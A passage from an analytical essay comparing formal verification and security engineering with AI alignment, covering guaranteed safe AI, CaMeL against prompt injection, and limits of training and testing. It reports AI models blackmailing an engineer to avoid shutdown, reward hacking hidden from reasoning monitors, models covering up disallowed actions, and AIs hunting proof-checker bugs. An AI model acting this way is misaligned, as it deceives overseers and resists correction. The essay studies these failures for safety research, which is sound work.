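Seventeen researchers, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia, set out a more general version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024). It has three parts:

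- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A water tank shows how they fit together. The tank holds 100 litres. According to the world model, an open valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute, a closed valve lets in none, and the controller acts once a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A neural network decides when to open the valve, but a simple program overrides it and closes the valve whenever the level is above 95 litres.

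If the level is 95 litres or less, it can be at most 100 a minute later. If it is above 95, the valve is closed and the level cannot rise. So a tank that starts at 100 litres or less never overflows. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network has a trillion parameters or chooses actions that would make the tank overflow. But it assumes that the valve lets in at most 5 litres a minute. If a faulty valve lets in 8, the level can go from 95 to 103 in a minute, and the proof, though still valid, does not apply to that tank.

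Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees. They rank possible world models, specifications and verifiers on scales that begin with no model or guarantee, so their proposal covers everything from ordinary testing to full proof. This makes the framework flexible, but "guaranteed safe" can then describe systems with very different amounts of evidence.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson criticised the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, so in the physical world they can at best guarantee the behaviour of an approximation, and probably only for a short time. Structural engineers use models of bridges to estimate tolerances, and Dickson thought that advocates of guaranteed safe AI were promising much more than this, for systems far harder to model.

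In the virus scenario, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of everything the sequence could do inside a human body, and no such model exists. The synthesis machine could instead check the sequence against a list of known pathogens. This specification is precise and useful, but a new virus could pass the check.

Dickson also pointed out that anyone can download a program and recheck a proof about it, but checking a proof about a machine means inspecting that machine, because the factory may have used a different part or someone may have altered the machine since.

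Omohundro defended the approach by focusing on systems that people design. He argued that designers should specify a class of adversaries and a safety criterion, such as never leaking a cryptographic key, and then build the system so that those adversaries provably cannot violate the criterion. On this view, engineers don't have to model the whole world, because they can choose parts of it that are easy to model, as the seL4 team did when it simplified its kernel.

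Omohundro's reply under Dickson's post also cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving was right, as the proofs about xv6 and Signal show. But those proofs concern software, and better provers do not provide a better model of the human body. The reply therefore works well for protecting keys and chips but much less well for the virus. An AI system could also persuade a person to do something harmful without touching the protected infrastructure.

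### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. ARIA first planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running an electricity grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that allows an action only with a mathematical guarantee. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

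ARIA has since changed the plan. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme director's revised thesis, gives two reasons. AI progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled an £18 million effort to train specialised models and spent the money on tools for AI agents that write proofs. A timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

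The new plan still includes physical systems, and some of its features address Dickson's objections. A monitor would compare observations with the world model while the system runs, and raise an alarm if they disagree. In the tank example, a rise of 8 litres in a minute would reveal the faulty valve, but perhaps too late to prevent a spill. Ammann also lists Dickson's portability problem as unsolved. A regulator needs some reason to believe that a proof applies to the machine in front of them.

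For neural controllers, the programme is pursuing *certificates*, which are easier to check than to find. A certificate might be a function that assigns each state of a power grid a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the grid reaches a safe state, the grid must settle there. An AI system can search for such a function by training another network, and a small checker then confirms that the number always falls. This check is still a network verification problem, so it is currently practical only for fairly small networks.

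A specification can be probabilistic, for example by limiting how much an AI system may raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. Somebody has to choose the limit and decide what counts as harm. Ammann treats this as a question for the people affected, and ARIA has funded work on how to combine their preferences. The thesis also leaves open how much the programme depends on AI systems already being reasonably aligned. A checker can reject a bad proof, but an uncooperative system could still write a misleading specification or do poor work.

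### Verifying the software that runs AI

By 2026 much of the effort had moved to guarantees about the ordinary software around AI models. This avoids the hardest questions, because the specification only has to describe files, messages and memory.

Keystone is an ARIA-funded project by researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes its plan to build verified software for serving language models to users. A company usually answers many customers' questions on the same graphics processor, so a flaw in this software could let one customer see another's data or stop the service for everyone. A proof that the software keeps customers' data separate would rule out such a leak, even if nobody understood the model.

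*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified limits on how much data an AI agent can send out of a network. If a model's parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes and the network lets out 1 gigabyte a day, copying the whole model out would take more than five years, whether a spy, an employee or the model itself did it. The agenda also proposes logs that provably record every action. Neither measure would stop an agent from sending a harmful message that fits within the limit.

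Such specifications are harder to write for some software than for others. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns that AI agents cannot simply replace popular programs with verified versions, because much of what those programs should do is recorded only in old emails and bug reports. A reader replied that some boundaries are easy to specify. For a sandbox, which isolates untrusted programs, the rule could be that no program inside can write to a file outside. The post recommends formal methods as a defense against AI-enabled hacking but does not present them as a general solution to AI safety.

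The same post reports that an advanced AI model searched five verification tools for bugs that could let them accept a false statement, and found such bugs in four, including Rocq and Z3. A person is unlikely to hit one of these bugs by accident, but an untrusted AI system could search for them to get a false proof accepted. Anyone who plans to accept proofs from such a system therefore needs a checker that can withstand attack. Checking each proof with several independent checkers, like those for Lean, reduces the risk.

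### CaMeL

AI agents that read email and web pages face an attack called *prompt injection*. A language model receives the user's instructions and the text it reads in the same form, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page and the model may follow it. Developers train models to resist such instructions, and attackers look for new wordings to get around that training.

NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics, that it believes supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Results in Gödel's tradition usually show that no single method works for every system. This does not rule out guarantees about one system designed so that its properties can be proved.

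*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents a design called CaMeL. CaMeL assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and limits what can happen when it does.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program:

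```
notes = read_file("meeting.txt")
address = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
send_email(address, report)
```

The second line calls another language model, which reads the notes but cannot use tools. An attacker who has edited the notes can influence what this model returns but cannot add a fourth line that deletes files, because the planner wrote the program without seeing the notes.

The attacker can still replace Bob's address with another one. The software that runs the program therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, similar to the "Secret" and "Top Secret" labels of the 1970s. `address` is labeled as coming from the notes, and `report` has a list of permitted readers. Like a reference monitor, the software checks every action before it happens, using a policy written in ordinary code. The policy could allow the email only if the recipient is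 already a permitted reader of the report, and otherwise ask the user.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. The assistant completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and CaMeL made the models process almost three times as much text. Some tasks fail because the planner cannot see the data. For example, if the user writes "do whatever this email asks", the planner cannot write the program without reading the email, and the design is meant to stop the assistant from obeying strangers' emails.

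This is a small loss by the standards of earlier guarantees, but the guarantee is narrow:

- An attacker can still make the assistant give a false summary of a document, because the summary is only text and triggers no action.
- Information can leak through the number or timing of actions. If a program fetches a web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the bills. This is a covert channel like the ones that troubled the builders of security kernels.
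- Someone has to write the policies. If they are too strict, users get so many requests for approval that they may stop reading them.
- Nobody has proved in a proof assistant that the software enforcing the policies is correct, so it belongs to the trusted computing base.

CaMeL, whose threat model covers an attacker who controls the data, also assumes that the planning model is trying to do what the user asked. If the planner pursued some other goal, the policies would still block the actions they forbid, but the planner could do anything they allow.

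## Which conditions made robust methods practical, and whether AI alignment meets them

CaMeL protects a user from instructions hidden in other people's documents, but it assumes that the planning model is trying to help. Nobody has a robust and practical way to ensure that it is. The same was true in 1972 of sharing a computer between people with different security clearances, but several robust methods have since become ordinary parts of browsers, phones and cloud services.

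The methods that spread met most of the seven conditions in this table.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| People can state the property precisely | Fiat-Crypto: correct arithmetic modulo a prime | Software that should tell parks from birds |
| A cheap check works without trusting the author | Rust's compiler, which checks memory safety in every build | Orange Book evaluations, some of which outlasted the hardware |
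| The protection depends on a small part | seL4 underneath the helicopter's Linux | GCOS III, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions to analyse |
| The replacement fits existing interfaces | HACL* functions in Firefox | miTLS, which programs call differently from OpenSSL |
| Users lose little speed and few features | HMAC, which adds three blocks of hashing to a 24-block packet | Goldwasser and Micali's encryption, which turns 128 bits into 131,072 |
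| Someone pays for it or can insist on it | Amazon's authorization engine | Digital's VAX kernel, cancelled when nearly complete |
| Failures are survivable while the method matures | SIKE, which browsers tested only alongside Curve25519 | Messages that someone recorded before their encryption broke |

Two of these conditions are close to necessary. A proof needs a stated property to prove, and nobody has a reason to believe it without a check. The others affect how far a method spreads, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. OAEP did not need an eager buyer because it was no less efficient than the padding it replaced. Makers of nuclear equipment accepted the slower programs that CompCert produces, though most programmers would not.

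The best evidence for the seven conditions comes from pairs of cases that differ mainly in one respect, because it is easy to fit seven conditions to a dozen cases whose outcomes are already known. HMAC and OAEP both needed little computation and came with proofs, but HMAC filled a gap and became an internet specification within about a year, while OAEP had to displace an existing padding and took four years. Amazon's engine and Digital's kernel both kept customers' existing software working, but Amazon was protecting its own service, while Digital had to find buyers. This second comparison is weaker because Amazon's engineers also had the benefit of thirty more years of work on proof tools.

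### Cost, regulation and disasters as rival explanations

Producing a proof is only part of what it takes to adopt a robust method, so needing fewer resources for it probably doesn't explain by itself why such methods spread. OAEP needed few resources from the start, but the standard changed only after a public attack. seL4 and its proof have been free to download since 2014, yet ordinary computers run other kernels because switching would mean giving up drivers, file systems and much else. Amazon, by contrast, spent four years on its engine. AI has cut the resources needed for a proof by more than a factor of ten, but it has done much less to reduce the other demands of adoption.

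Regulation does not explain the pattern either. The Orange Book came with free evaluation and a promised market, yet few manufacturers built A1 systems. Google adopted Rust in Android without any law requiring it. Rules have worked better where people already knew how to comply. For example, when US banks had to prove their customers wrong about disputed withdrawals, they reduced fraud with methods also available to British banks.

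Security disasters mostly led to better patching. Heartbleed brought OpenSSL money, volunteers and fuzzing, but nobody replaced OpenSSL with a verified library, because no complete one existed. Bleichenbacher's attack did lead to the adoption of OAEP, and an overflow in Python's SHA-3 code led Python to adopt HACL*. In both cases, a suitable replacement was already finished. After an AI disaster, people would probably also adopt whatever was ready at the time.

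### Stating what an aligned model does

Developers write down what they want from their models, Anthropic in a constitution and OpenAI in a Model Spec. A proof assistant could not use either document as a specification, because both are in ordinary language, and words like "honest" and "harmful" leave a great deal to the reader's judgement.

Developers usually supplement the document with demonstrations of good behaviour, but these don't fully specify the property either. Suppose every training example shows an assistant telling the truth to a user who is glad to hear it. "Tell the truth" and "please the user" both fit all the examples, and they differ only when a user would prefer a lie. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this ambiguity in real models. They trained two models on documents discussing different written specifications, then trained both on the same demonstrations. The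 two models adopted different values.

This result is partly hopeful, because it means a written specification can influence how a model extends its training to new cases. But the influence is statistical, so developers have to test the model to find out what it learned, whereas a proof that code meets a specification covers every input.

Narrower properties are easier to state. MASK, a 2025 benchmark for deception, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. As with certified robustness, nobody has to define the right answer, but the test has the same weakness: a model passes if it gives the same wrong answer both times. Properties of actions are easier still, since an engineer can specify exactly that an agent must never write to a certain file or send data to an unlisted address.

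Like memory safety, limits on an agent's access to files and network connections mean much the same thing in every system. But they constrain only what the agent does with its tools, so it can mislead its user without breaking any of them.

### Checking whether alignment training worked

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of its own models.

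In three tests that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Copies of it were then trained on different data, measured in tokens.

| Added training data | Amount | Unethical choices on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenes much like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
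| Similar scenes, in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More scenes with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, unlike in the tests, a user had the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it, without tools or any threat to itself. These conversations still worked as well as 28 times as much data modelled on the tests. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the figure was 19%.

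Anthropic also ran broader automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenes like the tests did not improve the audit results, and training on the advice conversations produced the best overall score. The same difference appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitation test scenes, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

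Training on near-copies of a test therefore removes the symptom but also makes the test less informative, because a good score is then weak evidence about other situations. Proof checking does not have this problem, because Lean accepts only valid proofs, however often an AI system has practised on the theorem.

The success of the advice data is encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues cannot fully explain it. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and say that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action. Even a perfect test score establishes little. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, its failure rate on trials of that kind is probably below about 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion similar uses. The trials provide no bound on the failure rate in situations unlike them.

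### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This can expose *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to fix a program might change the tests so the broken program passes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

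Suppose the model started with 100 hacks and left 11 of them unmentioned. If hacks rose by the same 26%, it ended with 126 and left 46 unmentioned. Anyone judging the run by the model's wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

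Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tests for such abilities can also arrive after a model's release. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

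Lindsey's team at Anthropic now looks for misbehaviour in a model's internal calculations, which may be harder for a model to disguise. These methods can catch problems that do not appear in the model's written reasoning, but they do not provide guarantees. The compact proofs of 2024 provided guarantees, but only for models with fewer than 10,000 parameters.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true even though the advice conversations succeeded, because Kutasov and colleagues measured one family of failures in older models, while Lindsey, writing seven months later, judges the company's training overall. Lindsey's team also has a reason to stress what training misses, since its work is meant to find it. Neither source supports the assumption that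 good behaviour on tests will carry over by default.

### Where a cheap check already helps

Well-known alignment failures can be measured well enough that AI systems can do much of the work of fixing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten problems that have public benchmarks. These included deception, flattery and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to guide its next attempt.

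The agents reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks they had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and did worse. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents.

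This resembles AI-written proofs, where a reliable way to reject bad attempts let agents try thousands of them. But a benchmark is a much weaker check than a proof assistant, because it samples behaviour and a method can raise the score without removing the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues therefore needed held-out tests. They contrast the ten failures they studied with harder tasks, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot judge. On those tasks, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes through. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although the benchmarks can quantify common failures.

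### A small part to rely on

A trained network has nothing like a kernel, because its behaviour comes from all its parameters together. Nobody can identify a few thousand of them and show that the others cannot cause harm. Engineers can instead put a small trusted part around the network, as CaMeL does and as the proposals for guaranteed safe AI would with a gatekeeper.

How much protection this gives depends on how much authority the network needs to do its job. The helicopter could fly without Linux, so its engineers could deny Linux authority over anything dangerous. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its accounts has to give the agent authority over those accounts. Similarly, a user who keeps everything inside one Linux guest on seL4 gives that guest access to all of it.

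A reference monitor also has to check every action that matters. It can check each payment an agent makes, but checking a memo that persuades a manager to make the payment is much harder.

### Replacement, speed and features

AI developers have one advantage over the builders of secure kernels, which is that their customers can switch products more easily. Most applications send text to a model and receive text back, so a customer can often switch to a safer model by changing one setting. Companies already release new models every few months, and customers expect to move to them. If somebody found a training method that made models reliably aligned, it could reach most users faster than seL4 or even HACL* did.

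Alignment training has also reduced models' abilities only slightly, and has sometimes improved them. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Methods that come closer to guarantees have larger drawbacks. With CaMeL, an assistant completes somewhat fewer tasks and processes far more text. Randomized smoothing reduces accuracy and protects against only tiny changes to the input.

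The largest loss may be time. A company that delays a model to study it loses sales to competitors that do not wait, just as a software company that spent an extra year on security could lose its market.

### Who can insist

Amazon paid for proofs partly because it ran the software itself and bore the cost of failures. AI companies also run their own models and would lose customers if a model blackmailed its users, so they have good reasons to fix visible failures. They have weaker reasons to prevent rare failures that would mostly hurt people who are not customers, and buyers cannot easily reward them for doing so. Buyers can compare models' scores on programming tasks, but like Akerlof's used-car buyers, who could not tell good cars from bad ones, they have no good way to tell which model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested.

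Some of the companies' own leaders accept that competition makes this worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argues for slower progress to give risk prevention time to keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but questions whether the industry should police itself, since Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Cheng noted in November that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment.

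Outside auditors could provide some of the pressure to use robust methods. But if AI companies choose and pay them, they will have the same reason as Common Criteria evaluators to ask few questions. Auditors can still usefully confirm that a company ran the tests it described, protected its models from theft and acted on warnings, but they cannot certify that a model is aligned, because no accepted test for alignment exists. The Orange Book dropped class A2 in 1983 because of the same limit, since nobody could supply the proofs that class required.

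*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legally requiring outside checks. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies, and the government could block dangerous training. These demands are more realistic than a requirement for proof because companies already know how to meet each of them.

### How much time there is

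The xv6 proof came 54 years after James Anderson's report. Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption took 16 years to influence a widely used encryption standard. HMAC, by contrast, went from its first presentation to use in TLS in about three years. Adoption can be quick once all the conditions are met, so most of the decades went into meeting them.

Alignment may have much less time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and write that companies are not on track to align the automated researchers.

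Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, and say that their own most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But even if the true date is ten years later, alignment researchers would have far less time than the builders of verified software had.

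AI could also speed up alignment work. Fitting 54 years of progress into one would take a 54-fold speed-up, while a 1.7-fold speed-up would still leave about 32 years. Proof writing has already improved by an amount closer to the larger figure, since verifying xv6 took about a thirty-seventh of the human effort that verifying seL4 did. But in that task the statement to prove was precise and the proof was easy to check. It is much harder to say how quickly AI can help people decide what the statement should be.

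Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. In 90 days, a single chip could complete 4,320 half-hour training runs like those Chen's agents used, so people could repair many of the failures they know how to measure. Verifying xv6 took slightly longer, 102 days, for two experts and their agents, who already understood the kernel and could draw on decades of theory.

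Waiting is possible only if failures are survivable. So far AI failures have been, though some have been serious. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. A system that did most of a company's research would have more opportunities to cause harm, including by interfering with its own correction. Maersk, by contrast, could rebuild its network after NotPetya because one copy of a vital directory had survived by luck and nothing was still attacking it.

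### Whether security is the right comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known case for learning from security in two 2017 dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. A security professional in the dialogues explains that ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one, while a security mindset means finding a design that depends on as few assumptions as possible.

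The dialogues use a file of passwords as an example. Someone worried that thieves might read the file could encrypt it and guard the key. A better design stores only a hash of each password, so the file contains no passwords to steal. Anderson's panel reasoned similarly when it preferred a small kernel to a long series of patches.

The second dialogue argues that extra care helps little if a project starts out far from success. It assumes that effort multiplies the odds of success, so an effort that raises one project's chance from 50% to 73% would raise another's from 1% to only 2.7%. On this view, adding tests and repairs to a basically unsound approach will not make it safe.

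Training has no attacker, but Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a system searching hard for plans that score well will reach strange cases its designers never considered. The designers' assumptions can then fail much as they would under attack.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison between computer security and AI alignment in a 2023 essay, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Security is hard because an intelligent opponent looks for the one flaw that defenders missed. Pope argued that developers of a new model face such an opponent only if their training has already gone wrong and produced one. He also argued that neural networks are much less fragile than the systems security engineers work on. Researchers can sometimes average the parameters of two related models and get one that works well, whereas averaging the instructions of two programs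 would produce nonsense.

The objection is right that AI alignment differs from software security in important ways. Training a model to give good advice also made it less likely to commit blackmail, whereas patching one buffer overflow does nothing about the next. Software repairs almost never spread like this unless someone changes the language or the compiler. Developers can also stop the training process, inspect it and run it again with different data, while security engineers have no such control over attackers.

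But some of the difficulty remains without an opponent. In Google's small run, nobody wanted the model to hide its hacks, but training rewarded high scores and penalised certain words, so the model learned to score highly without using those words. A penalty on the wrong thing was enough to damage a check that people relied on. Deployed models also have real opponents, who write jailbreaks and hide instructions in web pages, and the lessons of security apply directly to defending against them. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a model could itself become an opponent by learning to deceive the people who oversee it, which the security precedent cannot settle.

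Supporters of repair also argue that people learn what to fix by using a system. OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment. Anthropic did not know why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail until it had a model that did so, and its later models stopped doing it on the tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Successful repair should produce this drop, but unnoticed cheating would also lower the figures, so the method of measurement matters.

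In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent because a record of successful repairs is good evidence about systems whose failures people could notice and survive, but much weaker evidence about systems whose failures they might not notice or might not survive.

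### What guarantees and repair each need

Anyone who hopes for guarantees needs different conditions from someone who relies on repair.

| Condition | For a guarantee | For repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stated property | A precise definition that covers every case | Enough agreement to recognise a failure |
| Cheap, independent check | One that no bad system can pass | Tests that stay informative after developers train on similar cases |
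| Small part | Needed, inside the model or around it | Not needed |
| Existing interfaces, little loss | Needed for wide use | Usually met already |
| Someone who pays or insists | Needed early, before the method is useful | Needed mainly for failures that hurt outsiders |
| Survivable failures | Needed until the guarantee is ready | Needed for as long as anyone relies on repair |

The biggest obstacle to guaranteeing alignment as a whole is the lack of a definition of alignment, and making proofs easier to produce would not remove it. Fixing failures after they occur doesn't require a definition, but people must be able to notice the failures and recover from them, and more capable models could make both harder.

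Verified limits on what an AI agent can do fall between the two. A sandbox or a tamper-proof log has a property people can state, a small part to verify and an interface existing agents can use. It could make failures easier to detect and survive, giving people more chances to repair them, though it would not make a model honest. Someone still has to pay for such limits, and the limits protect less as companies give their agents more authority.
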